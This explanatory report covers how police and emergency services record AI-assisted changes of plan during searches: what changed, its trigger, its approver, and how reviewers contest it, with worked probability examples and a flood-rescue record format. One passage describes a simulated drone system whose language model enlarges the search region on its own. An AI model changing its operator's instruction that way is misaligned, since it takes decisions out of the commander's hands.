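# Accountable AI-assisted replanning in police and emergency operations: recording what changed, what triggered it and who approved it

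## Replanning and record-keeping in police operations

Replanning means changing routes, tasks or resources after an operation has begun. Police and emergency commanders do it throughout an incident, as new reports arrive and searches find nothing. Software now proposes some of the changes, such as taking a new search route, sending a different unit or moving a drone to another zone. Commanders remain answerable for those changes, so they need a record that allows them to explain each change and other people to dispute it.

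In a hypothetical search for a missing 78-year-old man, a planning program proposes at 14:02 that Team 3 leave a wooded park and search a riverside path, because a caller has reported an elderly man near the water. The commander accepts at 14:04. Two days later, a dog walker finds the man dead in a corner of the park that Team 3 had not reached. Months later, his family asks why the team left.

To answer, the police need to know what changed: which team moved, from where to where, and how much of the park it left unsearched. They also need to know what triggered the move. A trigger is the report, sighting, sensor alert or failed search that prompts a proposed change, in this case a phone call. A reviewer will also want to know the trigger's provenance, meaning where the information came from, who or what altered it on the way, and when. Finally, the police need to know who approved the move,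 with what authority and on what information.

A replan record is an entry for one change of plan that states what changed, what triggered it, who approved it and when each of these happened. The approval record is the part that shows who accepted, edited or rejected the proposal. An audit trail is an ordered set of records from which a reviewer can reconstruct the operation. Few deployed systems produce full replan records, but police forces already keep older kinds of records for other purposes that contain some of this information.

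### Who decides

An approval means little unless the person who gave it held command at the time. In the United States, that person is normally the incident commander. According to *Incident Commander*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a single incident commander is solely responsible, within the limits of their authority, for setting the response's objectives and making sure that activities serve them. Where several agencies share responsibility, they can agree on one commander or form what FEMA's *Incident Command Concept* calls a unified command, in which a group manages the scene together.

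British services divide command into three tiers, which the College of Policing's *Command structure* (2026) sets out for police. The strategic (gold) commander is responsible for the strategy and any limits on tactics. The tactical (silver) commander sets priorities and directs the response within those limits, and the operational (bronze) commander controls resources in one area or function. Under this structure, a bronze commander could probably move Team 3 within the park, but the silver commander would decide whether to move it out of the park into someone else's area.

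The title "incident commander" can mislead because it usually appears on a British bronze commander's tabard, as the College of Policing's *Initial response* (2026) notes, but in the United States it means the person in overall charge. Command also changes hands quickly. The first officer at the scene, whatever their rank, acts as initial incident commander until someone relieves them, and the force incident manager assumes initial command and control until the formal structure is in place. The College of Policing therefore tells commanders to document every transfer of role, with the date, the time and confirmation that the new commander has been briefed. Without that entry, a user name beside "accepted" in a software log would not show whether that person was in command at the time.

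Software that proposes a move has roughly the role of a human advisor. The National Ambulance Resilience Unit's *National Ambulance Service Command and Control Guidance* (2024) describes a tactical advisor as neither a commander nor a decision maker. The commander is responsible for decisions made on the advice, while the advisor is responsible and liable for the advice itself. The advisor's responsibility and liability have no obvious equivalent for a program. An inquiry can call an advisor as a witness and ask what they said and why, but it may have nothing to examine if nobody saved the program's proposal.

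### Decision logs and the reasons in them

A decision log is a commander's own written record of decisions and the reasons for them. In Britain, a trained note-taker called a loggist often keeps it. *Decision Logs* (Langer, 2025), a set of training slides, includes a sample entry with four fields: date, time, decision and reason. The decision is to set up an inner cordon at 200 metres. The reasons given are that 200 metres is the defined safety distance and that the cordon creates a safe working area and allows control over access and protective equipment.

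In its guidance, NARU also asks commanders to log the options they considered and rejected, any actions still outstanding, and decisions they deferred or did not take. For a replan, the rejected options can matter as much as the chosen one. The family in the example would want to know whether anyone considered sending a single officer to check the sighting while Team 3 finished searching the park.

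A log's later credibility depends partly on when its author wrote it. Langer summarises the rule that notes for use in evidence should be contemporaneous, meaning made at the time or compiled as soon as possible afterwards. NARU allows no more than 24 hours after the incident for a full write-up and requires services to keep the log book for at least 25 years. JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022), part of the shared doctrine of the British emergency services, asks for a short explanation if an entry is more than a few minutes late. It also forbids erasing, so the writer crosses out a mistake with a single line and initials it, leaving the original words readable. Version history in software similarly preserves the original text when someone changes an entry.

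The reasons themselves need some structure, and British police have a template for them in the College of Policing's *National decision model*. It has six elements, with the police Code of Ethics at the centre and the other five around it. Applied to the search, they might run as follows:

- Information: a caller has seen an elderly man by the river, and nobody has yet rung the caller back.
- Threat and risk: a fall into the water could kill him within minutes, but he could equally be lying in the park.
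- Powers and policy: the force may have a rule on searching near water.
- Options: move Team 3, wait for another team, or send one officer to check.
- Action and review: move the team, and set a time to reconsider the unsearched corner.

The model also includes questions for anyone who later reviews the decision, including a formal inquiry. One is how the decision maker identified and assessed the feasible options. The answer is the natural place to mention that a program suggested an option, although the model does not prompt for this.

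British guidance is inconsistent on how much a commander must write down. JESIP and NARU both call for a record of all decisions. The College of Policing, in its decision model, accepts that nobody can record every decision. It leaves much to professional judgement, with more serious incidents needing longer records. This is sensible for policing in general but fits replanning badly, because a change that looks minor at the time, such as moving one team, can turn out to be the most important decision of the day once people know where someone died.

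NARU acknowledges that commanders may be unable to document their risk assessment in the early stages of an incident, and adds that later scrutiny inevitably falls on those stages. *Capturing Real Time Decisions and Their Supporting Rationale in High-Risk Policing Environments* (Whitnall, 2021) describes poor recording of decisions as a weakness across most police jurisdictions. It starts from the coroner's inquest into the Lindt Café siege in Sydney, which brought intense scrutiny of the police commanders' key decisions. Under the College of Policing's *Record keeping* (2026), each level of command keeps its own log, so even a well-kept log covers only one commander's view. A single change of plan may appear in three logs at slightly different times, or in only one of them.

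### Incident forms, dispatch histories and recordings

FEMA publishes standard forms for American commanders as part of the Incident Command System (ICS). The incident briefing, ICS 201, contains a map, the current objectives, a timed list of actions and a summary of resources. It serves as a permanent record of the initial response, and an outgoing commander uses it to brief the next one. ICS 202 states the objectives for the coming operational period (the hours that a plan covers) and has a signature line for the incident commander's approval.

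ICS 204, the assignment list, is the form most relevant to Team 3. It shows the resources in each division or group and the work they are to do. Under FEMA's instructions, the incident commander must approve it, but the form has a signature line only for the person who prepared it. The instructions also allow assignments by radio or telephone, so a change in the middle of a period could easily happen without a new form.

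Such a change should at least reach the activity log, ICS 214, which every supervisor must maintain according to FEMA's *ICS-214*. The log provides material for after-action reports and helps agencies document reimbursement claims. In the District of Columbia health department's copy, DC Health's *Activity Log (ICS 214)*, the main table has two columns, one for the date and time and one for "notable activities" such as task assignments, completed tasks and injuries. "14:04, Team 3 reassigned to riverside path" would be a proper entry. A careful supervisor could add the reason for the move or the phone call that prompted it, but the form has no column for either.

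Control rooms produce a more detailed chronology through computer-aided dispatch (CAD), the software they use to record calls and assign units. A CAD event history normally contains the caller's details, the location, the type of incident, typed notes, the units assigned, each change in their status, and the time of every action at the terminal. These times are usually more reliable than handwritten ones, though staff can sometimes alter them. Arizona State University's *CAD Functional Requirements*, a specification for its campus police, requires an automatic time stamp on every transaction. It also requires that staff be able to override a stamp by hand, but the system must then record when they did so and label the new time as a manual entry, so that a reviewer can tell it from an automatic one.

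A computer-aided dispatch (CAD) history records little about why decisions were made. Many systems recommend the nearest available unit, and a dispatcher then makes the assignment. Without notes, the history looks the same whether the dispatcher weighed the recommendation against local knowledge or accepted it without reading it. Typed notes sometimes explain the decision, if someone had time to write them.

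The College of Policing lists several supplements to the written log: body-worn video, recorded telephone and online meetings, and updates over Airwave, the British emergency radio network. A radio recording could establish to the second when Team 3 received its order and in what words, but it would reveal what the commander was thinking only if the commander said it aloud. Body-worn video would show the planning screen only if the camera faced it.

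### System log, decision log and explanation

Software adds a system log, a record of what the software did, which people can easily mistake for one of the other records. For the search, it might include entries showing that the program generated a proposal at 14:02 from a caller report entered at 13:58, and that a user with the silver commander's account pressed "accept" at 14:04. The commander's decision log might read: "14:05. Team 3 to riverside. Possible sighting, and the bank will be dangerous after dark." An explanation is an account that someone gives to someone else, such as the letter the family eventually receives.

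In this example the two logs record the same event but different reasons for the decision. The program ranked the riverside highly because of the sighting, while the commander was also worried about nightfall, which the program's ranking may not have accounted for. Copying the program's stated rationale into the decision log to fill a gap would be a mistake. That rationale is an explanation shown to the commander before the decision, and the system log should preserve it as it appeared on the screen. Only the commander can say whether they read it or believed it.

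Explanations have the opposite weakness, because the people giving them know how events turned out and can select what suits them, intentionally or not. A family, a coroner and a trial judge will also want different accounts of the same two minutes. An explanation is therefore only as good as the records a sceptical listener can check it against. NARU similarly describes the commander's log book as something its author may have to rely on later to explain their actions.

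### Challenging a change of plan

While an operation is running, a commander can override the software's proposal by rejecting or editing it. The commander has perhaps a minute to decide and needs information that could change the decision: what triggered the proposal, how old and reliable that information is, what the team would leave undone, and what the alternatives are. A full technical history would get in the way. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026), a study with Virginia police officers, cites earlier research in which more detail on a display could improve accuracy but also raised mental load and slowed responses.

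Rejected proposals should be recorded just as accepted ones are. Suppose the commander had kept Team 3 in the park and the man had drowned. His family would ask why the team hadn't been moved, and the decision log might have no entry because the plan hadn't changed. The College of Policing wants the audit trail to cover inactivity as well as activity, and rejecting a proposal is a clear case of inactivity.

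The other kind of challenge comes afterwards, from people who were not in the control room. A court, an inquest (a coroner's inquiry into a death), a complaints body or a defendant in a criminal trial may examine the decision. British forces must by law refer deaths and serious injuries that follow police contact to an independent investigator (College of Policing, *Specialist operational resources*).

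Reviewers of this kind have months to work and cannot change the outcome. They have to reconstruct what the commander knew. The overview of the College of Policing's *National decision model* promises officers their organisation's support, even where harm results, if they assessed and managed their decisions reasonably in the circumstances existing at the time. Courts apply their own legal tests, but any fair review must separate the circumstances at 14:04 from later discoveries. Running the software again may produce a different proposal from the one the commander saw if the supplier has since updated the program or staff have corrected the map. The reviewer therefore needs the original proposal, the data behind it and the software version, with proof that nobody has altered them since.

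A defendant may need different information. Suppose that Team 3, on its way along the river, stops a man and arrests him for carrying stolen goods. The man's lawyer will want to know why officers were on that path, who the caller was, and whether the text on the commander's screen matched what the caller said, but may have little interest in whether the commander acted reasonably. Police records may be subject to disclosure, the rules under which one side in a case must hand material to the other. Legal duties to create such logs in the first place vary from country to country. The lawyer can test the call only if the force kept the original recording and can connect it to the proposal that moved the team.

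## Missing-person searches in Virginia: a proposal to log every change of plan

Zhou and colleagues propose that search software record this kind of link between each change of plan and the evidence behind it whenever the software helps to move a team or a robot. Their February 2026 study concerns fleets of small ground robots that police might one day use to look for missing people in towns. The log is one of six design requirements and gets only a few sentences, but those sentences describe most of a replan record. The proposal has little evidence behind it, because the researchers built neither a log nor a robot fleet for officers to try.

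The researchers held focus groups with eight police officers from five Virginia agencies: four detectives, a sergeant, a lieutenant, a captain and a major. All eight had worked on searches for missing people, and some of the senior officers had served as incident commanders. The agencies ranged from Fairfax City, with 69 sworn officers, to Fairfax County, with about 1,500. Each session lasted about 90 minutes. The researchers showed slides of robots patrolling a campus, then asked the officers how they search now and how they would use, for example, three robots in a residential area. They did not record audio, out of respect for police confidentiality. Two researchers took notes independently while a third led the discussion. The three merged the notes straight afterwards and kept the originals.

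The officers described current practice first-hand, but they were a small convenience sample from one region, and nobody can check their accounts against a transcript. Their views on robots are weaker evidence because those views concern imagined searches.

### How the officers plan and replan

A search starts with a profile of the missing person. Patrol officers fill in Virginia's standard lost person form, and detectives then typically have up to two hours to add history and verify the details. The most common profiles are children, elderly people with dementia, and people with mental health conditions. Officers know roughly what to expect of each, partly from experience and partly from *Lost Person Behavior*, a reference book by Robert Koester. The lieutenant estimated that about half of missing older adults are found on or beside sidewalks. Children tend to stay near familiar places and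 are drawn to water. Officers then adjust these expectations to the individual by listing places the person often visits or talks about, or has gone to when missing before.

The commander turns the profile into a plan on a map, starting from the last known point, which is the last place anyone can confirm the person was. Some plans mark points of interest, such as a former home, and points of danger, such as a pond. Others divide the map into areas, either zones for different teams or rings that spread outwards from the last known point. Others follow linear features such as sidewalks, creeks and roads. Officers told the researchers that they rarely have detailed routes in advance. Team leaders divide up their zones on site.

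The plan then changes as teams report clues, sightings and places where they found nothing. After each round of debriefing, the commander may move the assumed last known point, rerank the points of interest, redraw zones or reassign teams. One officer described starting in the innermost ring and moving outwards as time passed and reports confirmed or disproved the early theories. A single credible sighting could easily cause several of these changes at once.

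The officers found it hard to keep everyone working from the same information while this was going on. They had no single program for it and combined separate mapping tools with paper references. Most were also short-staffed. "Even small reductions in workload matter," the lieutenant said, and any plan to record more has to take the added work into account.

### The proposed log

The findings stop at this point, and the researchers' own inferences begin. From what the officers described, Zhou and colleagues derive six requirements for future search software:

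1. Route planning that adapts in real time to debriefs, sightings and failed searches, uses the officers' own concepts (rings, points of interest and so on), and justifies each update.
2. Robots that carry out assigned tasks under light supervision and report their progress.
3. One map on which a commander can direct both people and robots, by drawing or with short commands in plain language.
4. An editable profile of the missing person, which officers revise as evidence arrives.
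5. Computer vision that presents possible sightings as leads, with adjustable sensitivity and an easy way to dismiss them.
6. A traceable record of replanning and reassignment, linking each change to its trigger, its approver and the time of approval.

The log is the sixth requirement, but it depends on some of the others. If an officer edits the profile and the program then ranks the park above the river, the edit is part of the reason for the change. If a team is moved because of a camera alert, a reviewer will want to know how sensitive the alert setting was.

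The researchers describe the contents of the log in two places. For each change it suggests, the software should show what changed, what triggered it (with links to the underlying evidence) and what uncertainty remains, so that the commander can accept, edit or reject it. Each update that the commander approves should leave a record of what changed, which evidence triggered it, who approved it and when. The second list leaves out the remaining uncertainty. This may be an oversight, but it matters because a commander who accepted a proposal knowing it was doubtful made a different decision from one who thought it was certain. Neither list clearly provides for keeping proposals that the commander rejected.

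It is also unclear how much the officers want a log. The reported findings include no request for one and no account of an officer struggling to justify a past search. The researchers infer the need from the pressure of constant replanning and from their view that a search must be defensible as well as effective. The inference is reasonable, because inquests and complaints often focus on such decisions. However, the officers described a different problem, mental overload, which a badly designed log would worsen.

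### How an empty search changes the probabilities

Search planners can often express the remaining uncertainty as a number. *Speed, slope, and synchrony* (Hashimoto, Aung and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three quantities they use. The probability of area is the chance that the missing person is in a given area. The probability of detection is the chance that searchers would find the person if the person were there. Multiplying the two gives the probability of success, which is the chance that searching that area will find the person.

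In an invented example, an 81-year-old woman with dementia has walked out of a care home. Sector A is a wooded park behind the home, Sector B is a group of streets with back gardens, and Sector C is a path along a creek. A planning program gives the sectors starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 of containing her. Team 2 sweeps the park, with a detection probability of 0.7, and finds nobody.

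In 100 searches that began this way, the woman would be in the park in 50, in the streets in 30 and by the creek in 20. A team searching the park would find her in 35 of those 50 cases and miss her in 15, so it would come back with nothing in 65 searches out of 100. After a failed search, the probabilities are therefore 15/65 for the park, 30/65 for the streets and 20/65 for the creek, or about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31. She is now twice as likely to be in the streets (Sector B) as in the park, so the program proposes moving the team there.

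The general rule is an application of Bayes' theorem. If the searched sector had probability p and the search had detection probability d, the sector's new probability is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

and the probability of every other sector is divided by (1 − pd), which is the overall chance that the search would find nothing.

If d is 0.4 instead of 0.7, the team would find the woman in 20 of the 50 searches in which she is in the park and miss her in 30. Among the 80 searches in which she is not found, Sectors A and B tie at 0.375 each, with Sector C at 0.25. If d is any lower, the park remains the likeliest place. The tipping point is 1 minus the ratio of Sector B's starting probability to Sector A's, here 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. The proposal to leave the park therefore depends on a single number that the commander may never have seen. A replan record has to include d and its source.

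Some programs hardly estimate d. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves, 2026) describes a drone planner that cuts a cell's probability to near zero once a drone has visited it and seen nobody, which amounts to setting d close to 1. In the invented search, this would cut the park's probability to almost zero and raise the streets' to about 0.60, so the case for moving would look overwhelming.

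Different methods can also give different figures for the same search. The US National Search and Rescue Committee's *Land Search and Rescue Addendum* (2011), the federal guidance on searches over land, tells planners to subtract what a search has "searched out" of a sector and leave the other sectors unchanged. After the sweep with d = 0.7, that gives 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20. The ranking is the same, but Sector B is at 0.30 instead of 0.46, and a reviewer comparing two logs could mistake this for a disagreement unless each log notes its method. One advantage of subtraction is that the total falls as searches fail, which is a sign that the person may not be in the search area at all. Rescaled figures always add up to 1, so the planner can't see this sign in them unless they include a sector for "elsewhere". If the program had reserved 0.10 for elsewhere and reduced the three sectors in proportion,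 the failed sweep would have raised that figure to about 0.15.

### Where the detection probability comes from

A mistaken value of d can send a search to the wrong place for a long time. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships listened for its flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later had to decide what that silence meant when calculating where the wreck might be.

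The analysts put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9, and capped it there because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic about detection. Past crashes suggested that a single beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one; if they survived or failed together, the chance was 0.72. The analysts averaged these figures, giving a weight of one quarter to the independent case and three quarters to the other, and got 0.77. Every location within range of the ships' tracks therefore kept only 23% of its previous weight before rescaling.

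The analysts doubted the beacons, so they also drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map, in water that the ships had covered thoroughly. Search teams found it in April 2011, after a week of renewed searching. The French investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues conclude that the beacons' failure probably caused the long and difficult search. Anyone can follow and dispute this reasoning because the analysts wrote down the 0.77 and each assumption behind it.

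Police searching a park cannot spend months on the question, but they can calculate a rough value. Planners measure how easy something is to detect by its sweep width, the width of a strip in which a perfect searcher would find as much as a real searcher finds over a wider area. Dividing the sweep width by the spacing between searchers gives the coverage, C, and a common formula then gives the detection probability, d = 1 − e^(−C). With a sweep width of 17 metres, d is about 0.70 when searchers are 14 metres apart and about 0.40 when they are 33 metres apart. A short-staffed team that spreads out to cover the same ground could therefore lower d from the higher value in the invented search to the lower one.

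The sweep width is often a guess. The National Search and Rescue Committee regards field experiments in the kind of terrain being searched as the only way to determine it. Experiments in American forests have produced values from 17 metres, for an inconspicuous adult in dense woodland in Washington State, to 142 metres, for a highly visible adult in a Virginia wood in winter. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that planners may be relying on unvalidated figures for searchers' movement and on simplified models of detection.

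Drone software can use map data instead. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026), in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, simulated searches based on three real cases from Yosemite National Park, with tree cover taken from satellite-based data. The drones had a detection probability of about 40% at the missing person's location. The program multiplied tree cover by 0.665 before discounting its observations, because discounting by the full amount would have made it learn too slowly in dense forest. The researchers chose 0.665 because it gave a stable rate of updating. A look through complete tree cover therefore counted for about a third as much as a look at open ground, instead of nothing. This is a sensible choice in a simulation, but a police log that recorded only "source: tree cover data" would omit the fact that someone had also tuned the number.

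### A replan record for the move

The following is a full record of the decision to move Team 2. All of the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Team 2 leaves Sector A (wooded park) for Sector B (streets and gardens) |
| What this leaves undone | No second sweep of Sector A; no team in Sector C |
| Trigger | Team 2 debrief at 20:12: sweep complete, nothing found |
| Provenance of the trigger | Team leader by radio; operations desk typed a summary; recording and written debrief on file |
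| Starting probabilities | A 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.20, from dementia profile version 2, which the commander approved at 18:10 |
| Detection probability in A | 0.70 |
| Source of that figure | Program's calculation: 14 m spacing from the assignment sheet, 17 m sweep width from the supplier's default for dense woodland |
| Updated probabilities | A 0.23, B 0.46, C 0.31, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Expected detection in the next search | 0.70 in every sector, program default |
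| Remaining uncertainty | B leads A only if detection in A was above 0.40; the woman may be outside all three sectors |
| Alternatives on the screen | Sweep A again; send Team 2 to C |
| Proposal | Planner version 4.2, on screen at 20:14 |
| Decision | Accepted at 20:17 with an edit: a patrol car covers the park gate |
| Approver | Lt. Carver, incident commander since 19:30 |
| What the approver saw | Map, updated probabilities and summary; did not open the written debrief |
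| Reason, in the approver's words | "Getting cold. She could be in a garden or a shed. Keep the gate covered." |
| Next review | 21:15, or on any sighting |

The entry is long, but the commander supplies only the decision, the reason and the review time. Software could fill in almost everything else if the debrief and the assignment sheet are already in the system and the program keeps the version of each that it used. The record would also need a format that other systems can read and some protection against later changes.

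Several fields go beyond what Zhou and colleagues ask for. The log records unfinished work because a move is also a decision to stop doing something else. The tipping point of 0.40 lets a commander assess the remaining uncertainty in a few seconds by checking whether the sweep was at least that good. The lieutenant's starting time confirms who held command.

The National Search and Rescue Committee already asks for much of the information needed. Its guidance calls for a written or recorded debriefing as soon as possible after the search. Its sample checklist covers the number of searchers, the distance between them, the visibility, the distance at which they could detect something, any gaps in the area and whether the team recommends searching it again. A planner can calculate d from these answers. In the invented record, the program took the spacing from the assignment sheet, before anyone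 had walked through the park.

### How a reviewer would contest it

Suppose a groundskeeper finds the woman in the park the next morning, alive but with severe hypothermia, and her daughter asks for a review. The reviewer has to judge whether the program's figures were reasonable at 20:17. Finding her in Sector A does not show that they were unreasonable, because they gave a 23% chance that she was there.

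The arithmetic is easy to repeat, and it is correct. To check the detection probability, d, the reviewer compares the 14-metre spacing with the written debrief, which says that only three of the seven planned searchers arrived and that they walked about 33 metres apart. That lowers d to about 0.40 and turns the streets' two-to-one lead into a tie. The debrief was in the building when the lieutenant approved the move, but neither the lieutenant nor the program had read it.

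GPS tracks from the searchers' phones or radios could confirm the spacing and show how quickly they moved. Hashimoto and colleagues analysed 61 tracks from 13 real searches in Virginia. Searchers making a quick pass along a road or trail moved at 0.53 metres per second, against 0.39 for those sweeping an area back and forth. If Team 2 swept the park at the faster speed, the reviewer would have reason to ask how carefully they looked. A track would not prove that they searched carelessly, because speeds vary with the terrain and the searcher, and the data can be noisy. The researchers had to exclude some tracks and correct errors in others.

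Both the daughter and the police could also challenge the sweep width. A default value from dense forest may be too low for a Virginia park in winter. If so, the team was more likely to find the woman, if she was there, than the program assumed, and the case for leaving was stronger. The police could use this argument to answer the daughter's criticism of the spacing, but they would need evidence about the park, such as a detection experiment in similar woodland.

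The daughter may have a better argument about the starting probabilities. She says she told a detective at 17:50 that her mother had twice wandered to the pond in the park that month. Version 2 of the profile does not mention this. If the sectors should therefore have started at 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the tipping point rises to about 0.58, and after a sweep with d = 0.40 the park is still more likely than the streets, by 0.47 to 0.33.

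Errors of this kind can do more harm than ordinary imprecision. Dantas and colleagues ran simulations in which a drone planner started with maps of varying quality. It found 52.46% of the victims with an exact map, 40.97% with a map containing heavy random errors, and 37.60% with a uniform map, which treats every place as equally likely. With a map strongly biased in a consistent direction, it found only 20.23%. The missions were synthetic, so the percentages do not carry over to a police search. Still, they are a good reason to keep each version of the profile and record who supplied what, since a missing fact about the pond would bias every later calculation in the same direction.

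The police can also answer this objection. The best place to search next is the one where searchers have the highest chance of finding the person, which is not necessarily where the person is most likely to be. Three people sweeping the woods again would have had a detection probability of 0.40, whereas checking gardens and sheds might achieve 0.70. With the daughter's preferred starting figures, another sweep of the park has a 0.19 chance of success and a search of the streets has a 0.23 chance. The move to Sector B is therefore still narrowly justified if both searches would have taken about the same time.

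The reviewer would have to treat that answer with some care, because it may show that the decision was good without showing why the lieutenant made it. The program assumed 0.70 everywhere, so it never made this comparison, and the lieutenant mentioned gardens and sheds but not the difficulty of searching the woods. The reviewer might fairly conclude that the move was defensible, that the display made the case for it look stronger than it was, and that someone should have entered the written debrief before the program recalculated.

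A commander does not have to follow the numbers. The National Search and Rescue Committee insists that mathematics cannot replace good judgment in the field, but warns that pure intuition is "harder to justify later". If the lieutenant had rejected the proposal and kept the team in the park because three people could not have searched it properly, one sentence in the record giving that reason would have justified the decision better than any figure on the screen.

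### Which changes deserve a record

Zhou and colleagues want an entry for every software-supported update and every reassignment of a robot. This is reasonable for automatic logging, because storage is cheap, but it becomes a burden if a person has to read and approve each entry. In simulations by Dantas and colleagues, the planner rebuilt its routes 64 times in a single mission under some settings, the maximum the test allowed. At half a minute each, approving these changes would take a commander 32 minutes.

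Frequent replanning did not necessarily help. With the least demanding coverage target, the planner reached its limit of 64 replans regardless of the number of drones, and a single drone found fewer than 5% of the victims. In a separate comparison that held total computing time fixed, replanning did not measurably improve on the original routes. Police teams replan for better reasons, such as a new sighting, so these results may not apply to them. But the results suggest that a long list of approved changes does not by itself show that a search was well run.

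The researchers also leave a tension between two of their requirements unresolved. The second is for robots that need only light supervision, because commanders are already overloaded. The sixth is for a record of who approved each reassignment. If the robots reassign themselves, there may be no approver to record.

*UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more autonomy. In its simulated forest searches, an officer describes the task and the search region, and a large language model then directs the drones. When a drone reaches its waypoint and has seen nobody, the model assigns it another without asking the officer. In one scenario, the system also enlarges the search region by itself. Assigning a new waypoint inside the region carries out the officer's instruction, but enlarging the region changes that instruction and spreads the same drones over more ground.

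That difference could serve as the basis for a threshold. The software would log everything, and a commander would have to approve a change, and so create a full replan record, only if it did one of the following:

- moved a team, robot or drone out of its assigned sector, or ended a search before it was complete;
- altered the boundary of the search area;
- changed the last known point, the profile or a detection probability enough to put a different sector in the lead;
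- sent people into greater danger, for example near water after dark.

The same threshold would apply to rejected proposals. For smaller changes, the commander could give a standing approval, such as "robots may reorder their stops within Sector B until 21:15". The log would then name the person who authorized each movement, without the commander having to approve each one separately. Limiting the number of proposals also matters because people tend to approve them without careful review when they arrive too often.

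Any threshold will let some important changes through. Small moves can add up, as when a drone shifts a little further east at each waypoint until nobody is watching the western edge. Someone also has to decide what counts as small. Zhang and colleagues leave that to the language model, which they instruct to ignore small deviations when checking formations and to explain its verdict in one or two sentences. A police force should probably set the limits itself, in advance, and record them in the log. It could also have the software list the minor changes at each debrief, so that the commander can review their combined effect once an hour instead of approving each one.

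Most searches will need much less than this. The National Search and Rescue Committee cites research in which searchers found 81% of missing people within 12 hours and 95% within 24. In the early hours, teams mostly make quick checks of likely routes and hazards, and the committee's guidance keeps its detailed calculations for the area searches that follow if those checks fail. It also allows for a small search to have no written plan. In those early hours, one line in the log giving the time, team, destination and reason would be enough, without probabilities.

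The threshold should also apply to corrections. If the operations desk enters Team 2's written debrief at 20:40, the program will lower d from 0.70 to 0.40 and Sector B's lead will disappear. A log that covered only movements would miss this event because no team has moved. But the correction gives the lieutenant a reason to reconsider the park while the woman may still be alive, and a reviewer will want to know whether anyone told the lieutenant.

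## A flood rescue example: building the record in software

Zhou and colleagues list what a log of replanning should contain, but leave open how software should write the entries and what it should do when one is missing. *TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence; Chang and Chang, 2026) addresses both questions. It defines a standard record of the reasoning behind an automated decision and bars the software from making any lasting change without one. Chang and Chang illustrate the design with a simulated flood rescue. They chose its numbers to show how the record works and did not measure performance, so the example can expose gaps in the design but is not evidence that the design would save anyone.

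### A confident forecast that does not move the boat

Four residents are waiting at Riverside Apartments. The response has one boat, one survey drone, a human incident commander, and a program that contains a planner and a model that predicts how plans will turn out. The planner generates three options. The boat could take the short North Channel, the drone could inspect that channel first, or the boat could take the South Detour, which is longer but known to be open. Debris blocks the North Channel, but the program's data show only that nobody has checked it.

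The model gives the northern trip a success value of 0.92. Two other scores come with the forecast. Support, here 0.28, indicates how far the situation falls within the conditions the model is meant for. The out-of-distribution score, here 0.82, indicates how much the situation differs from the data the model learned from. High support and a low out-of-distribution score are reasons to trust the forecast more. Chang and Chang give no formulas for these scores in the example, and real systems calculate them in various ways.

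Suppose the model learned from 500 boat trips in floods up to one metre deep, and the water is now three metres deep. The model will still return a number, as it does for any input. A commander who sees only "0.92" cannot tell that no trip in the data resembled this one.

TRACE stores the forecast as a record about a single claim. The full format has 33 fields, and these do most of the work in the flood example:

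| Field | Meaning | Entry for the northern trip |
|---|---|---|
| claim_text | The statement under test | The boat can get through the North Channel before the deadline |
| claim_type | The kind of statement, which sets the standard of evidence | Predictive |
| evidence | What the claim rests on | Success 0.92, support 0.28, out-of-distribution 0.82 |
| policy_version | The set of tests and thresholds in force | Version in use at the time |
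| failed_gates | Pass-or-fail tests that the claim failed | Support |
| missing | Information that could settle the claim | A current observation of the channel |
| repair | A step that could supply it | A limited drone inspection |
| final_status | The verdict on the claim | Defer |
| consumer_actions | What other software did after reading the verdict | Hold the boat |
| revision_history | Links to earlier versions of the claim | None, as this is the first version |
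| provenance | The inputs and processing stage behind each field | The model's forecast |

"Defer" and "hold" belong to different parts of the system. "Defer" is a verdict on the evidence, and "hold" is an action that the plan-control software takes in response. Because the two are separate, a cautious service can hold a boat on evidence that another service would accept.

The drone inspection then needs its own record for the claim that the drone can reach the channel and return safely. That record covers the battery, the weather and whether the action is reversible, and it clears only the inspection. When the drone finds the debris, the program adds a second version of the northern claim, with the verdict "reject" and a link to the first version, which stays readable with its 0.92 unchanged. The South Detour then gets a record that includes a current route report, the boat's capacity, the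 deadline and, where the service requires it, the incident commander's approval. The program clears the southern trip and cites the exact version of the record that authorised it.

The hold looks wise in this story because Chang and Chang put debris in the channel. If the channel had been clear, the first record would have been identical, and the residents would have waited through a drone flight for nothing. Chang and Chang call this a false hold. They want a future experiment to measure how often false holds happen, how much delay the records add, and how many poorly supported actions the records prevent. Until someone runs that experiment, nobody knows whether the delays would do more harm than the mistakes the records prevent.

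The outcome also depends on thresholds that the example doesn't state. Suppose the policy requires support of at least 0.50. If a manager had lowered that to 0.25 that morning and relaxed the out-of-distribution limit to match, the boat would have gone north on the same forecast. Whoever sets the thresholds makes part of the decision in advance, so a reviewer needs to know who set them and which version applied.

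A more obvious gap for police and rescue services is that none of the format's 33 fields is reserved for the approver's name, command role or time of approval. A service could put these details under consumer_actions, but it would have to decide to do so. Chang and Chang state that a favourable verdict does not give the software a commander's authority, so an emergency version of TRACE would need a dedicated approval record alongside the verdict. Even that record would not show how carefully the commander had read the verdict.

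### When the logging service fails

Chang and Chang compare their rule to a database's write-ahead log, which records each intended change before the database makes it, so that the database can recover after a crash. They also require the software to fail closed, meaning that it must withhold the action if a record is incomplete or unreadable, or if the decisive evidence is unavailable. Delaying a database update rarely hurts anyone, but waiting may be the most dangerous option in a flood.

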